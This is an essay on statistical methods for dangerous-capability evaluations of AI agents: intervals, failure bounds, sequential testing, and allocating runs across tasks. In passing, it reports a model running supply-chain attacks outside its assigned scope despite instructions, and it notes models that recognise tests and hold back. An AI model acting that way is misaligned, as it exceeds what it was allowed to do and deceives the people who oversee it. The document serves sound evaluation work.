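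The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage, so its intervals are wider than necessary. Wilson's intervals are narrower, but their coverage is sometimes slightly below 95%. If the main worry is underestimating a dangerous capability, the exact interval seems the safer default. The number of runs matters much more than the choice of method. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the exact interval would shrink to 21–40%.

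Bayesian intervals are easier to interpret because, given the prior, a 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. But the prior can matter a lot when there are few runs. Suppose a sceptic starts with the prior that someone with a uniform prior would reach after seeing the agent fail eight times. After 3 successes in 10 new runs, the sceptic's interval is 6% to 40%, compared with 11% to 61% for the uniform prior. An evaluator who uses an informative prior should therefore also report the result with a neutral one, especially if the evaluator has a stake in the outcome.

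With several hundred runs, the methods nearly agree. A cheating rate of 7.8% in 475 runs corresponds to 37 runs, for which the textbook interval is 5.4% to 10.2% and Wilson's is 5.7% to 10.6%. (Both treat the runs as independent, although many of them share a task.)

### What the average number of steps adds

A pass-or-fail score treats a run that stops one step short of the end the same as a run that never gets started. This loses important information when no agent finishes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, before Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones. All seven would have scored zero on that range if only completed attacks counted, but the number of steps they completed showed clear progress.

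The same applies to the comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in AISI's first report on Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, and Fisher's test of 3 successes against 0 gives a p-value of 0.21. But on average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16.

Whether that gap of six steps is more than chance depends on how much the runs varied, which the averages limit but do not show. If each of the three finished runs counts as 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18. The standard error of the average is 2.2 steps if all seven stopped near step 18, and 4.8 if some stopped at the very start and the rest one step from the end. For Opus 4.6, it could be anything from almost zero to 5.0. The gap is therefore between 0.9 and 2.7 times its standard error, which ranges from no real evidence of a difference to fairly strong evidence. A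 list of the steps completed in each run would show how much the runs varied, and with only ten runs per model it would be short.

The average also weights every step equally. Finding a machine on the network counts as much as stealing the data at the end, even if the first takes a single command and the second takes hours. Because later steps depend on earlier ones, an agent that gets stuck early gets no credit for later steps it might have managed. The score measures how far the agent got, which is only loosely related to how many of the 32 skills it has.

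Two agents can have the same average and pose different risks. An agent that always stops at step 22 has the same average as Mythos Preview but never completes the attack. Readers need both the average and the number of completed attacks to learn that three of Mythos Preview's runs succeeded and to judge how far the other seven got.

### When the rate is the finding

In September 2026, AISI published a test of how often models attacked targets outside their assigned scope during simulated security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. A single case would show that a model sometimes behaves this way, but AISI claimed that GPT-6 Astra does so more often than the older models, and how well the results support that claim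 depends on the number of runs.

Help Net Security gives the percentages but not the number of runs behind them. If both models had the same number of runs, each must have had at least 48 to produce both percentages after rounding. With 48 runs each, there would be 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be strong evidence of a difference (Fisher's test gives p = 0.006, and the exact intervals are 17–44% and 1–17%). But the percentages also fit 7 attacks in 24 runs for Astra and 1 in 16 for Sol, which gives p = 0.11. With ten runs each, the closest possible counts would be 3 and 1, which gives p = 0.58.

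Fisher's test treats all runs as independent, so even 48 runs per model could be weaker evidence than they seem if they came from, say, twelve scenarios with four runs each.

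## How many failures show that an agent lacks a capability?

Failed runs can put an upper limit on an agent's success probability, but that limit never reaches zero. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, finished none of its ten runs on The Last Ones. If its success probability had been 30%, the chance of ten failures would have been 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so a rate that high is unlikely. At 20%, the chance is about 11%, which is too high to rule that rate out.

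### The bound after zero successes

An agent with success probability p fails n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that still fits the results, the evaluator solves for the p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The result is the one-sided 95% upper bound. After ten failures it is 26%. (The two-sided exact interval has an upper limit of 31%, but a claim that a rate is low needs only a one-sided bound.)

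When the number of runs, n, is large, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Runs, all failed | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
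| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 2,995 | 0.09997% | 0.10017% |

The last four rows give the smallest number of runs, all failures, needed to rule out success rates of 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%. Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs. Animal researchers have the same problem with pilot studies, which typically use 5 to 20 animals. In *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments*, Sorzano, Tabas-Madrid and colleagues (2017) point out that if one animal in five responds to a treatment, the true response rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 71.6%.

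Evaluators can reach 300 runs by giving an agent 30 tasks ten times each. If every run fails, the agent's average success rate on those 30 tasks is probably below 1%. But the upper bound on its success rate for any single task is still 26%. An agent that solved one task a quarter of the time and never solved the others would average only 0.8%.

The 300 runs provide weaker evidence about other tasks of the same kind, because runs of one task tend to have the same outcome. The usual correction, which Kaur applies to prompts written from a common template, divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, well within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, they are equivalent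 to about 55, and the bound is above 5%.

These bounds also apply only to the agent as tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was good enough.

### Would a safe agent pass?

If a test requires 29 runs without a success, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 5% chance of passing. A much safer agent that succeeds 1% of the time still has a 25% chance of failing, which is a false alarm. Scoring errors can have the same effect: if the scorer wrongly marks 1% of failed runs as successes, an agent with no ability at all also has a 25% chance of failing.

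An agent with a tenth of the forbidden rate passes about three times in four, and an agent with half of it passes a little more than one time in five. These proportions are nearly the same at every threshold. AISI similarly says that confidence in an argument that a system is too weak to be dangerous should fall as test results approach the threshold.

The remedy is to run more and allow a success or two. Factory inspectors do this when they sample a batch of goods. Their plans specify a sample size and an acceptance number, the most defects a sample may contain before they reject the batch. If an evaluator allows one success, the number of runs must be large enough that an agent at the forbidden rate would have no more than one success only 5% of the time:

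(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed, no success allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

An agent whose success rate is a tenth of the forbidden rate passes about 92% of the time if the evaluator allows one success, and about 97% if two are allowed. Allowing one success requires roughly 60% more runs than allowing none, and allowing two requires roughly twice as many runs as allowing none.

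One genuine success shows that an agent has the capability, even if the agent passes the evaluation. In that case, the evaluator can claim only that the agent probably succeeds in fewer than 10% of runs.

### Stopping early

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes effort when the answer is clear early on. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s to let factory inspectors stop as soon as they had enough evidence. Evaluators could use the same test for a dangerous capability.

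1. The evaluator picks a rate that would be too dangerous, say 10%, and one that would be acceptable, say 1%. The evaluator also picks two error rates: a 5% chance of clearing an agent at 10% (a missed danger) and a 5% chance of flagging an agent at 1% (a false alarm).
2. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. After a success, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.10/0.01 = 10, because a success is ten times as likely from the dangerous agent. After a failure, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91.
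3. If the ratio reaches (1 − 0.05)/0.05 = 19, the evaluator stops and flags the agent. If it falls to 0.05/(1 − 0.05) = 1/19, the evaluator stops and clears it.
4. Otherwise the evaluator does another run.

With these numbers, an agent that fails its first 31 runs is cleared. Each success offsets about 24 failures, so an agent with one success cannot be cleared before run 57. Two successes in the first 19 runs flag the agent, which happens 58% of the time if its true success rate is 10%. The test therefore tends to flag an agent sooner than it clears one. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), from RAC, a reliability centre of the US Department of Defense, gives a worked example with devices that must survive for 20 hours. The inspector can reject the devices after a few failures in a row, but needs at least 20 survivors in a row to accept them.

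A fixed test with the same two error limits takes 61 runs and allows up to two successes. For an agent that succeeds 1% of the time, the sequential test takes about 40 runs on average, about a third fewer. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a US Census Bureau working paper, notes that the sequential test's stopping limits are approximations. They work well in this example, where the true chance of missing a danger is almost exactly 5% and the true chance of a false alarm is about 2%.

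*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats a negative claim as a one-sided test of whether the success rate is below a safety threshold. It reports savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is truly absent. Applied to published evaluations, its methods show that several widely cited negative results had too little statistical power for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. This is easy to believe given the numbers above, since ten failures in ten runs cannot rule out a success rate of 25%.

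The saving is relative to a test that also limits false alarms. An evaluator who is willing to flag many safe agents can still rule out a success rate of 10% or higher with 29 runs, if the agent fails all of them.

Stopping early is safe only if the evaluator sets the rules in advance. Suppose an evaluator who needs 29 failures in a row sees a success, blames the set-up and starts again. With up to three tries, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 13% chance of producing that streak, instead of 5%. Discarding a run because of a real fault is reasonable, but the evaluator should check failed runs for faults in the same way as successful ones.

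Human testers often choose each new test based on the result of the last. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proposes statistical tests whose error rates hold however the auditor picks the cases and whenever the auditor stops. The auditor tries to refute two claims: that the system has no failure modes, and that the auditor will find one. The system fails the audit if the auditor refutes the first claim and passes if the auditor refutes the second. If the auditor refutes neither, the audit is inconclusive. This third outcome would also be useful in dangerous-capability evaluations, where a few failed attempts by the agent can easily be mistaken for a finding that the agent is safe.

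### Several capabilities at once

Most evaluations cover more than one capability, and each test is another chance to wrongly conclude that the agent lacks one. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time at each of ten dangerous tasks, and the evaluator runs each task 29 times, there is a 38% chance that the agent will fail all 29 runs of at least one task and appear unable to do it.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, the error rate for each test falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the number of runs required without a success rises from 29 to 51. The chance of wrongly clearing the agent on any of the ten is then at most 5%, no matter how the results are correlated.

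Evaluators need the correction if they report on each capability separately, clearing some and flagging others. They don't need it if they clear the agent only when all ten tests find no dangerous capability. An agent with even one of the capabilities would then be cleared by mistake only if the test for that capability missed it, and the chance of that is already below 5%.

Other corrections take advantage of this. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use Simes's method as well as Bonferroni's. Simes's method sorts the tests by p-value, which here is the probability of seeing so few successes if the agent succeeded at the forbidden rate. It then compares the smallest p-value with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. On its own, Simes's method can only show that at least one of the ten capabilities is below the threshold. Hommel's method applies the same comparison to every subset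 of the tests, so it can draw conclusions about individual capabilities. If the agent fails every run of all ten tests, 29 runs of each are enough. Both methods assume that the results are independent or tend to go the same way.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) concedes that Bonferroni is not the most powerful correction, but defends it because it gives a valid confidence interval for every measure and works with sequential testing. The intervals seem useful in dangerous-capability evaluations, since a reader may care about a different threshold from the one the evaluator chose.

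Testing more tasks also makes a false alarm more likely, and lengthening the tests to avoid missing dangers increases that chance further. An agent with a 1% success rate on each of the ten tasks has only a 5% chance of passing all ten 29-run tests, and a 0.6% chance of passing all ten 51-run tests. To keep the overall chance of each kind of error below 5%, the evaluator would need about 140 runs per task, or 1,400 in all, and would have to allow up to five successes on each task.

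### How much should a clean result change one's mind?

Kaur approaches negative results through the likelihood ratio, the same quantity that the sequential test uses. If a procedure draws out the harmful behaviour with probability q₁ from a dangerous model and q₀ from an acceptable one, n clean trials multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Ten failed runs on a cyber range can be strong evidence that an agent isn't dangerous, or almost no evidence, depending on how often a dangerous agent would finish the range. Suppose an acceptable agent would finish it in 1% of runs. If a dangerous agent would finish it in 30%, ten failures cut the odds of danger by a factor of 32, so someone who started at even odds should now put the probability of danger at 3%. If a dangerous agent would finish it in only 2% of runs, the same ten failures lower that probability from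 50% to 47%.

Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the ceiling on evidence of safety is the factor from a clean result, meaning one with no harmful responses. Kaur calculates this for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, assuming that an acceptable model does harm half as often as a dangerous one. If a dangerous model does harm on 1% of prompts, a clean result cuts the odds of danger by a factor of about 14. At 0.1% the factor is 1.3, and at 0.001% it is 1.003. Even with 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the dangerous model's rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers need another kind of evidence for harms that rare.

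Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output, and gives the 1% case as an example. In that case, the dangerous model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts on average, and the acceptable one about 2.6. One harmful output is fewer than expected from either model, so it is also evidence for the acceptable model, though weaker evidence than a clean result. By Kaur's formulas, the dangerous rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a single harmful output to be evidence of danger and still be weaker evidence than a clean result.

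A test that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide as much evidence as thousands of weak trials. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, its failure multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. Now suppose a single prompt draws out harm with probability 0.1% from a dangerous model and 0.05% from an acceptable one. If the prompt fails, it multiplies the odds by only 0.999/0.9995, or about 0.9995. It takes 4,391 of these failures to reduce the odds to 1/9 of their starting value, which matches Kaur's figure of roughly 4,400.

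A high success rate against unacceptable models is not enough, though. If a team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed attack changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Five failed attacks by that team would be weaker evidence than one by the first team.

The percentages for the attackers are illustrative, and the cost of one attack isn't comparable to that of one prompt. Kaur stresses that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last, has run one trial. Whether that trial costs less than 4,391 prompts depends on the expert's time.

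To learn q₁, the evaluator has to run the same test on a model that is known to have the capability. Kaur found that almost no laboratory reports the result. For The Last Ones there is such a model, the older checkpoint of Mythos Preview, but its ten runs leave a 95% interval of 7% to 65%. At the lower end, ten failures by another agent would cut the odds that it is equally capable by a factor of less than 2. At the upper end, the factor would be more than 30,000. The runs of the known model thus limit what anyone can conclude from the failures of another. (A model that recognises a test and holds back would make those failures less informative still.)

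### A null result with 153 people

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with risky laboratory work found no significant effect, but it could easily have missed one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models from the summer of 2025, with safety classifiers off, and 76 to use only the internet.

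The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

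Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without language models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.15. That ratio is inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out the relative effect it was designed to detect. The tasks were much harder than expected, which left too few successes to compare the two groups reliably. The researchers calculated that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. For 80% power, it would have needed roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

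Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group (p = 0.059). When the researchers split the work into 22 steps, the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the steps depend on one another, so this is much weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to give it less weight than the planned analysis.

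The trial provides better evidence of absolute ability than of uplift. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 succeeded, which gives an exact 95% interval of 1.4% to 13% for the completion rate. Most novices would therefore fail, even with the equipment and materials at hand. This is somewhat reassuring about a single novice with a 2025 model, but much less so if many people try or if they have better models.

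### Choosing the error rates

The 5% in all these calculations is a convention, and conventions from other fields may protect the wrong party. *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans*, a guide to factory inspection, gives 5% as the usual chance of rejecting a good batch and 10% as the usual chance of accepting a bad one, so the standard plan protects the manufacturer more than the customer. It advises lowering the chance of whichever error is more serious, which in a dangerous-capability evaluation is usually failing to detect a dangerous capability.

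Ordinary significance tests have a similar problem. They assume there is no effect and limit the chance of wrongly claiming one. If an evaluator takes "no significant evidence of the capability" to mean that the agent is safe, nothing limits the chance of missing a danger, and a smaller evaluation is more likely to make the agent appear safe. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test instead requires the evaluator to show that the success rate is below the threshold, so having too few runs makes it harder to claim safety.

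Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from the losses that each wrong decision would cause. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. Releasing the model is the better choice only if the probability that it is dangerous, multiplied by L, is no greater than the probability that it is safe, so the odds of danger must be 1/L or lower.

If missing a dangerous agent is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the odds that the agent is dangerous have to fall to 1 to 100 before the evaluator clears it. In the earlier comparison between an agent that succeeds on 10% of runs and one that succeeds on 1%, each failure divides the odds by 1.1. An evaluator who starts from even odds therefore needs to see 49 failures with no successes. If the evaluator starts with a 10% chance that the agent is dangerous, 26 are enough.

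People will disagree about L, but the number of runs required is not very sensitive to it. Raising L from 100 to 1,000, so that a missed danger counts as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, increases the number from 49 to 73. The success rate that counts as dangerous matters far more. With L at 100, distinguishing an agent that succeeds in 1% of runs from one that succeeds in 0.1% takes 509 runs. Evaluators should probably put more effort into justifying the threshold than into choosing between a 5% and a 1% error rate. The developer should not make these choices alone, because it pays for a delay but bears only part of the harm from a missed danger.

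False alarms are also easier to correct. After an unexpected success, the evaluator can read the transcript and run the task again, but evaluators seldom recheck a clean result. This favours a first test that flags too many agents, followed by a closer one. The follow-up has to be planned in advance, though. For example, an agent with one success in 29 runs might get 17 more and pass if none of them succeeds. This lowers the false-alarm rate for an agent that succeeds 1% of the time from 25% to 7%, but raises the chance of clearing an agent that succeeds 10% of the time from 4.7% to 7.2%.

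The harm from missing a danger depends partly on how soon someone else would notice it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models an evaluation as a set of tests ordered by severity, in which the most dangerous ability detected is a lower bound on the most dangerous ability the system has. In this model, poor tests make the estimate of danger too low and delay detection after a system crosses a threshold. If another evaluation is due in a month, a 5% chance of a miss may be tolerable, because two independent evaluations with that miss rate would both miss the danger only 0.25% of the time. But if both use the same flawed set-up, the second may miss it for the same reason as the first.

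## Should the budget go to more tasks, more runs or longer runs?

An evaluator with a fixed budget can test an agent on more tasks, run each task more often, or let each run continue longer. More tasks help most if the claim is about a kind of task, such as capture-the-flag exercises in general. More runs are enough if the claim is only about the tasks in the suite. Longer runs can change the quantity being estimated, because a larger token budget can raise the agent's success rate.

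### The variance of an average score

Suppose an evaluator picks N tasks at random from a large population of similar tasks and runs an agent m times on each. Let B be the between-task variance. A run with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), and the within-task variance, W, is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks. Averaging m independent runs divides W by m, so the observed success rate on a random task has variance B + W/m. Averaging over N independent tasks divides that by N:

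variance of the average score = (B + W/m) / N

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gave this decomposition for language models. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding runs shrinks only the second.

Suppose a suite of 40 tasks has between-task variance B = 0.15 and within-task variance W = 0.10. For pass-or-fail tasks, B and W add up to the variance of one run on a random task, so these values imply an average success rate of 50%. They are realistic for current agents. W was about 0.11 in the programming runs of Bjarnason and colleagues. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, reports similar results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved each of the mixed tasks half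 the time, W would be 0.083 and B would be 0.167.

The table gives the standard error of the average score in percentage points.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error, claim about similar tasks | Standard error, claim about these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
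| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

With 40 tasks, going from one run per task to five cuts the standard error for similar tasks from 7.9 points to 6.5. Going from five to ten cuts it only to 6.3, and even unlimited runs would leave it at 6.1. The levelling-off after five runs in the International Network's joint exercise fits this pattern. Using 400 runs for five attempts at each of 80 tasks, instead of ten at each of 40, lowers the standard error from 6.3 to 4.6.

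Five runs per task is not always the right number. Miller's rule is to add runs until W/m is small compared with B, so an erratic agent needs more. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes W twice as large as B. Compared with one run per task, two runs then cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

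The formula gives another reason not to lower the temperature to reduce noise. Miller considers true-or-false questions with the same even spread of success probabilities. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each success probability becomes 0 or 1. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per question, the total variance is unchanged, but with several runs it is higher than before, because repeating runs no longer reduces it.

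### When the tasks are the whole subject

If the claim is only about the tasks in the suite, the between-task term drops out, because the evaluator has tested every task the claim covers. The variance is then W/(mN), so only the total number of runs matters, and the standard error keeps falling as that number grows, as the last column of the table shows.

Some claims are this narrow, for example when a developer has defined a safety threshold as a score on a particular suite, or wants to know whether a new version does better than the old one on the same tasks. But readers who see "the agent solves half of expert-level cyber tasks" will usually take it as a claim about such tasks in general, so the larger standard error applies.

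NIST points out that the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for the general claim but gives intervals that are too wide for the narrow one. For the narrow claim, an evaluator who ran 40 tasks once each would report a standard error of 7.9 points when the correct figure is 5.0. Calculating the smaller figure requires running some tasks at least twice, because W and B can't be separated with only one run per task.

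With a single cyber range, N is 1. If ranges varied as much as the tasks in this example, the standard error of the agent's success rate across ranges would be about 40 percentage points after ten runs on one range. The evaluator couldn't calculate this standard error from the results, because B can't be estimated from one range.

All of this assumes the tasks are a random sample, which they almost never are. Evaluators choose tasks they can build, reset and score automatically. If those tasks are easier for agents than real attacks, the average score overstates how often agents would succeed in real attacks. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't fix this bias, and the standard error doesn't include it.

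### Why repeat tasks at all?

Running 200 tasks once each gives a much more precise estimate of how an agent would perform on similar tasks than running 40 tasks five times each. Evaluators still repeat tasks, partly because they want to know about individual tasks and partly because it takes a lot of work to design a new task, check that it is solvable and make sure the scoring works.

If a new task costs c and a run costs r, the total cost is N(c + mr). The number of runs per task that gives the smallest variance for a given total is

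m = √( (W / B) × (c / r) )

If a task costs $1,000 and a run costs $10, the best number of runs per task with the variances above is about eight. A budget of $60,000 pays for 55 tasks with eight runs each, which gives a standard error of 5.4 points. The standard error changes little across a wide range of runs per task. It is 5.5 points with five runs on each of 57 tasks and 5.6 with 20 runs on each of 50 tasks, but it rises to 6.5 with one run on each of 59 tasks. If the tasks already exist, c is zero, and the evaluator should use every available task once before repeating any.

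METR launches six runs per task. With GPT-5's mix of outcomes, six would be the best number if a task cost about 70 times as much as a run. That ratio seems plausible for tasks that skilled professionals have to complete under timed conditions before METR can use them.

### Tasks that come in families

The formula treats tasks as independent, but many suites contain groups of closely related tasks. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, with up to 20 in a family, and *RangeFactory* uses each of its attack chains four times. An agent that can solve one task in a family can often solve the others, so adding a task to an existing family provides less information than adding a new kind of task.

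Clustered standard errors, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, correct for this. For every pair of tasks in the same family, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' distances from the overall average. The products are mostly positive if related tasks tend to succeed or fail together. The evaluator then adds them to the ordinary variance, counting each pair in both orders:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (sum of the products) / N²

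Miller compared the two methods on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one (1.34 points against 0.44). On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was nearly twice as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

Suppose the 40 tasks in the example came from ten families of four, with a correlation of 0.5 between the scores of tasks in the same family. The standard error with five runs per task would rise from 6.5 points to about 10. Clustered standard errors are unreliable with only about ten families, and are usually too small.

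Repeated runs of one task are also a cluster. The easiest way to avoid counting them as independent results is to average each task's runs and calculate the standard error from those averages.

### Comparing two agents

McNemar's test pairs two agents' results on shared tasks when each result is a pass or a fail. When each task has an average score instead, Miller recommends calculating the difference between the agents' scores on each task and then the standard error of those differences. The variance of the average difference is

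(variance of A's task scores + variance of B's task scores − 2 × their covariance) / N

The covariance is positive if the agents tend to find the same tasks hard. If the two variances are equal and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

Pairing also changes how much repeated runs help. Suppose two agents each have B = 0.15 and W = 0.10 on the 40 tasks, and their true success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8.

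| Runs per task for each agent | Standard error of the difference, unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 points | 8.1 points |
| 5 | 9.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 8.9 points | 4.5 points |

Going from one run per task to five cuts the unpaired standard error by 18% and the paired one by 38%. Pairing removes most of the variance between tasks, so a larger share of what remains is chance variation between runs, which repetition reduces. An evaluator comparing a new model's dangerous capabilities with the last model's therefore has more reason to repeat tasks than one estimating a single model's average.

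Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times each of two agents would have to go through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified for an evaluator to detect a difference between them. Their formula is

n = 2 × ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ )²

where σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score from one pass to the next and Δ is the true difference. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. The columns use the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that they measured.

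| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 passes | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of passes needed. At the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 passes per agent, or 4,500 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 passes, or 18,000 runs. At 95% power, detecting the 2-point gain would take 15 passes.

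These numbers assume that scores follow a normal distribution and that both agents have the same, known standard deviation. The first assumption is fairly safe because scores from 11 of the 12 configurations passed a test for normality, although with ten passes each the test would detect only large departures. The second assumption makes the smallest entries too low. An evaluator who has to estimate the standard deviation from the same results needs about 10 passes instead of 9 for a 2-point gain, and can't estimate it from a single pass per agent.

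Dangerous-capability suites have far fewer than 500 tasks, so their scores vary more between passes. With 40 tasks and a within-task variance of 0.10, the standard deviation of one pass is 5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would then take 99 passes per agent, and a 10-point difference would take 4.

The table also applies only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. With the example's variances and correlation of 0.8, the true difference between two agents would vary enough from task to task to leave a standard error of 1.1 points, however many times they ran. If one agent were really 2 points better on issues of this kind, even unlimited runs on 500 of them would have less than a 50% chance of showing it.

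*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that for many common metrics even five to ten responses per item are too few. The method also covers human raters, who often disagree, so the figure doesn't apply directly to tasks where the harness checks for a hidden string. It is more relevant when people or other models grade the output.

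### Pooling results across tasks

An evaluator with five runs per task can analyze each task separately, which gives very wide intervals, or combine all the results into one average, which hides the differences between tasks. A hierarchical model is a compromise, which statisticians call partial pooling. The evaluator assumes that the tasks' success probabilities come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the results, and uses it to refine the estimate for each task.

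For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of runs across a suite, and its success probabilities on the tasks follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 1.8 (an intraclass correlation of one third). If the agent fails all five runs of one task, those runs alone give a one-sided 95% upper bound of 45% on its success probability for that task. Combining the five failures with the suite's distribution gives a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 6.8, which has a mean of 3% and an upper bound of about 15%. If the agent succeeds in two of five runs on another task, the same method lowers the estimate from 40% to 31%.

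Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at AISI (2025) present software for such models in *HiBayES*. They designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. A statistical model can have several levels, such as runs within tasks, tasks within domains, and domains within AI models. The software uses Bayesian methods to estimate all the levels together and reports the uncertainty at each.

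In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and about 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives a success rate of 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with a much wider interval. That estimate is better if coding and reasoning matter equally. But two domains provide very little evidence about how much domains vary in general, so the width of the interval depends heavily on the prior.

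NIST tested a related method, generalized linear mixed models, on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions were similar to those from simple averaging, but had narrower intervals. The method needs more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. It also estimates how difficult each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. If evaluators use human judgement to choose a mix of easy and hard tasks, the mix may therefore be different for the agent.

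Partial pooling is risky in dangerous-capability evaluations because it pulls unusual results towards the average, and the unusual result may be the one that matters. If an agent is bad at most cyber tasks but good at one kind of exploit, partial pooling will discount part of that success as luck. The low upper bound after five failures likewise holds only if the task resembles the others. Evaluators should probably report the raw counts for the most dangerous tasks next to the pooled estimates.

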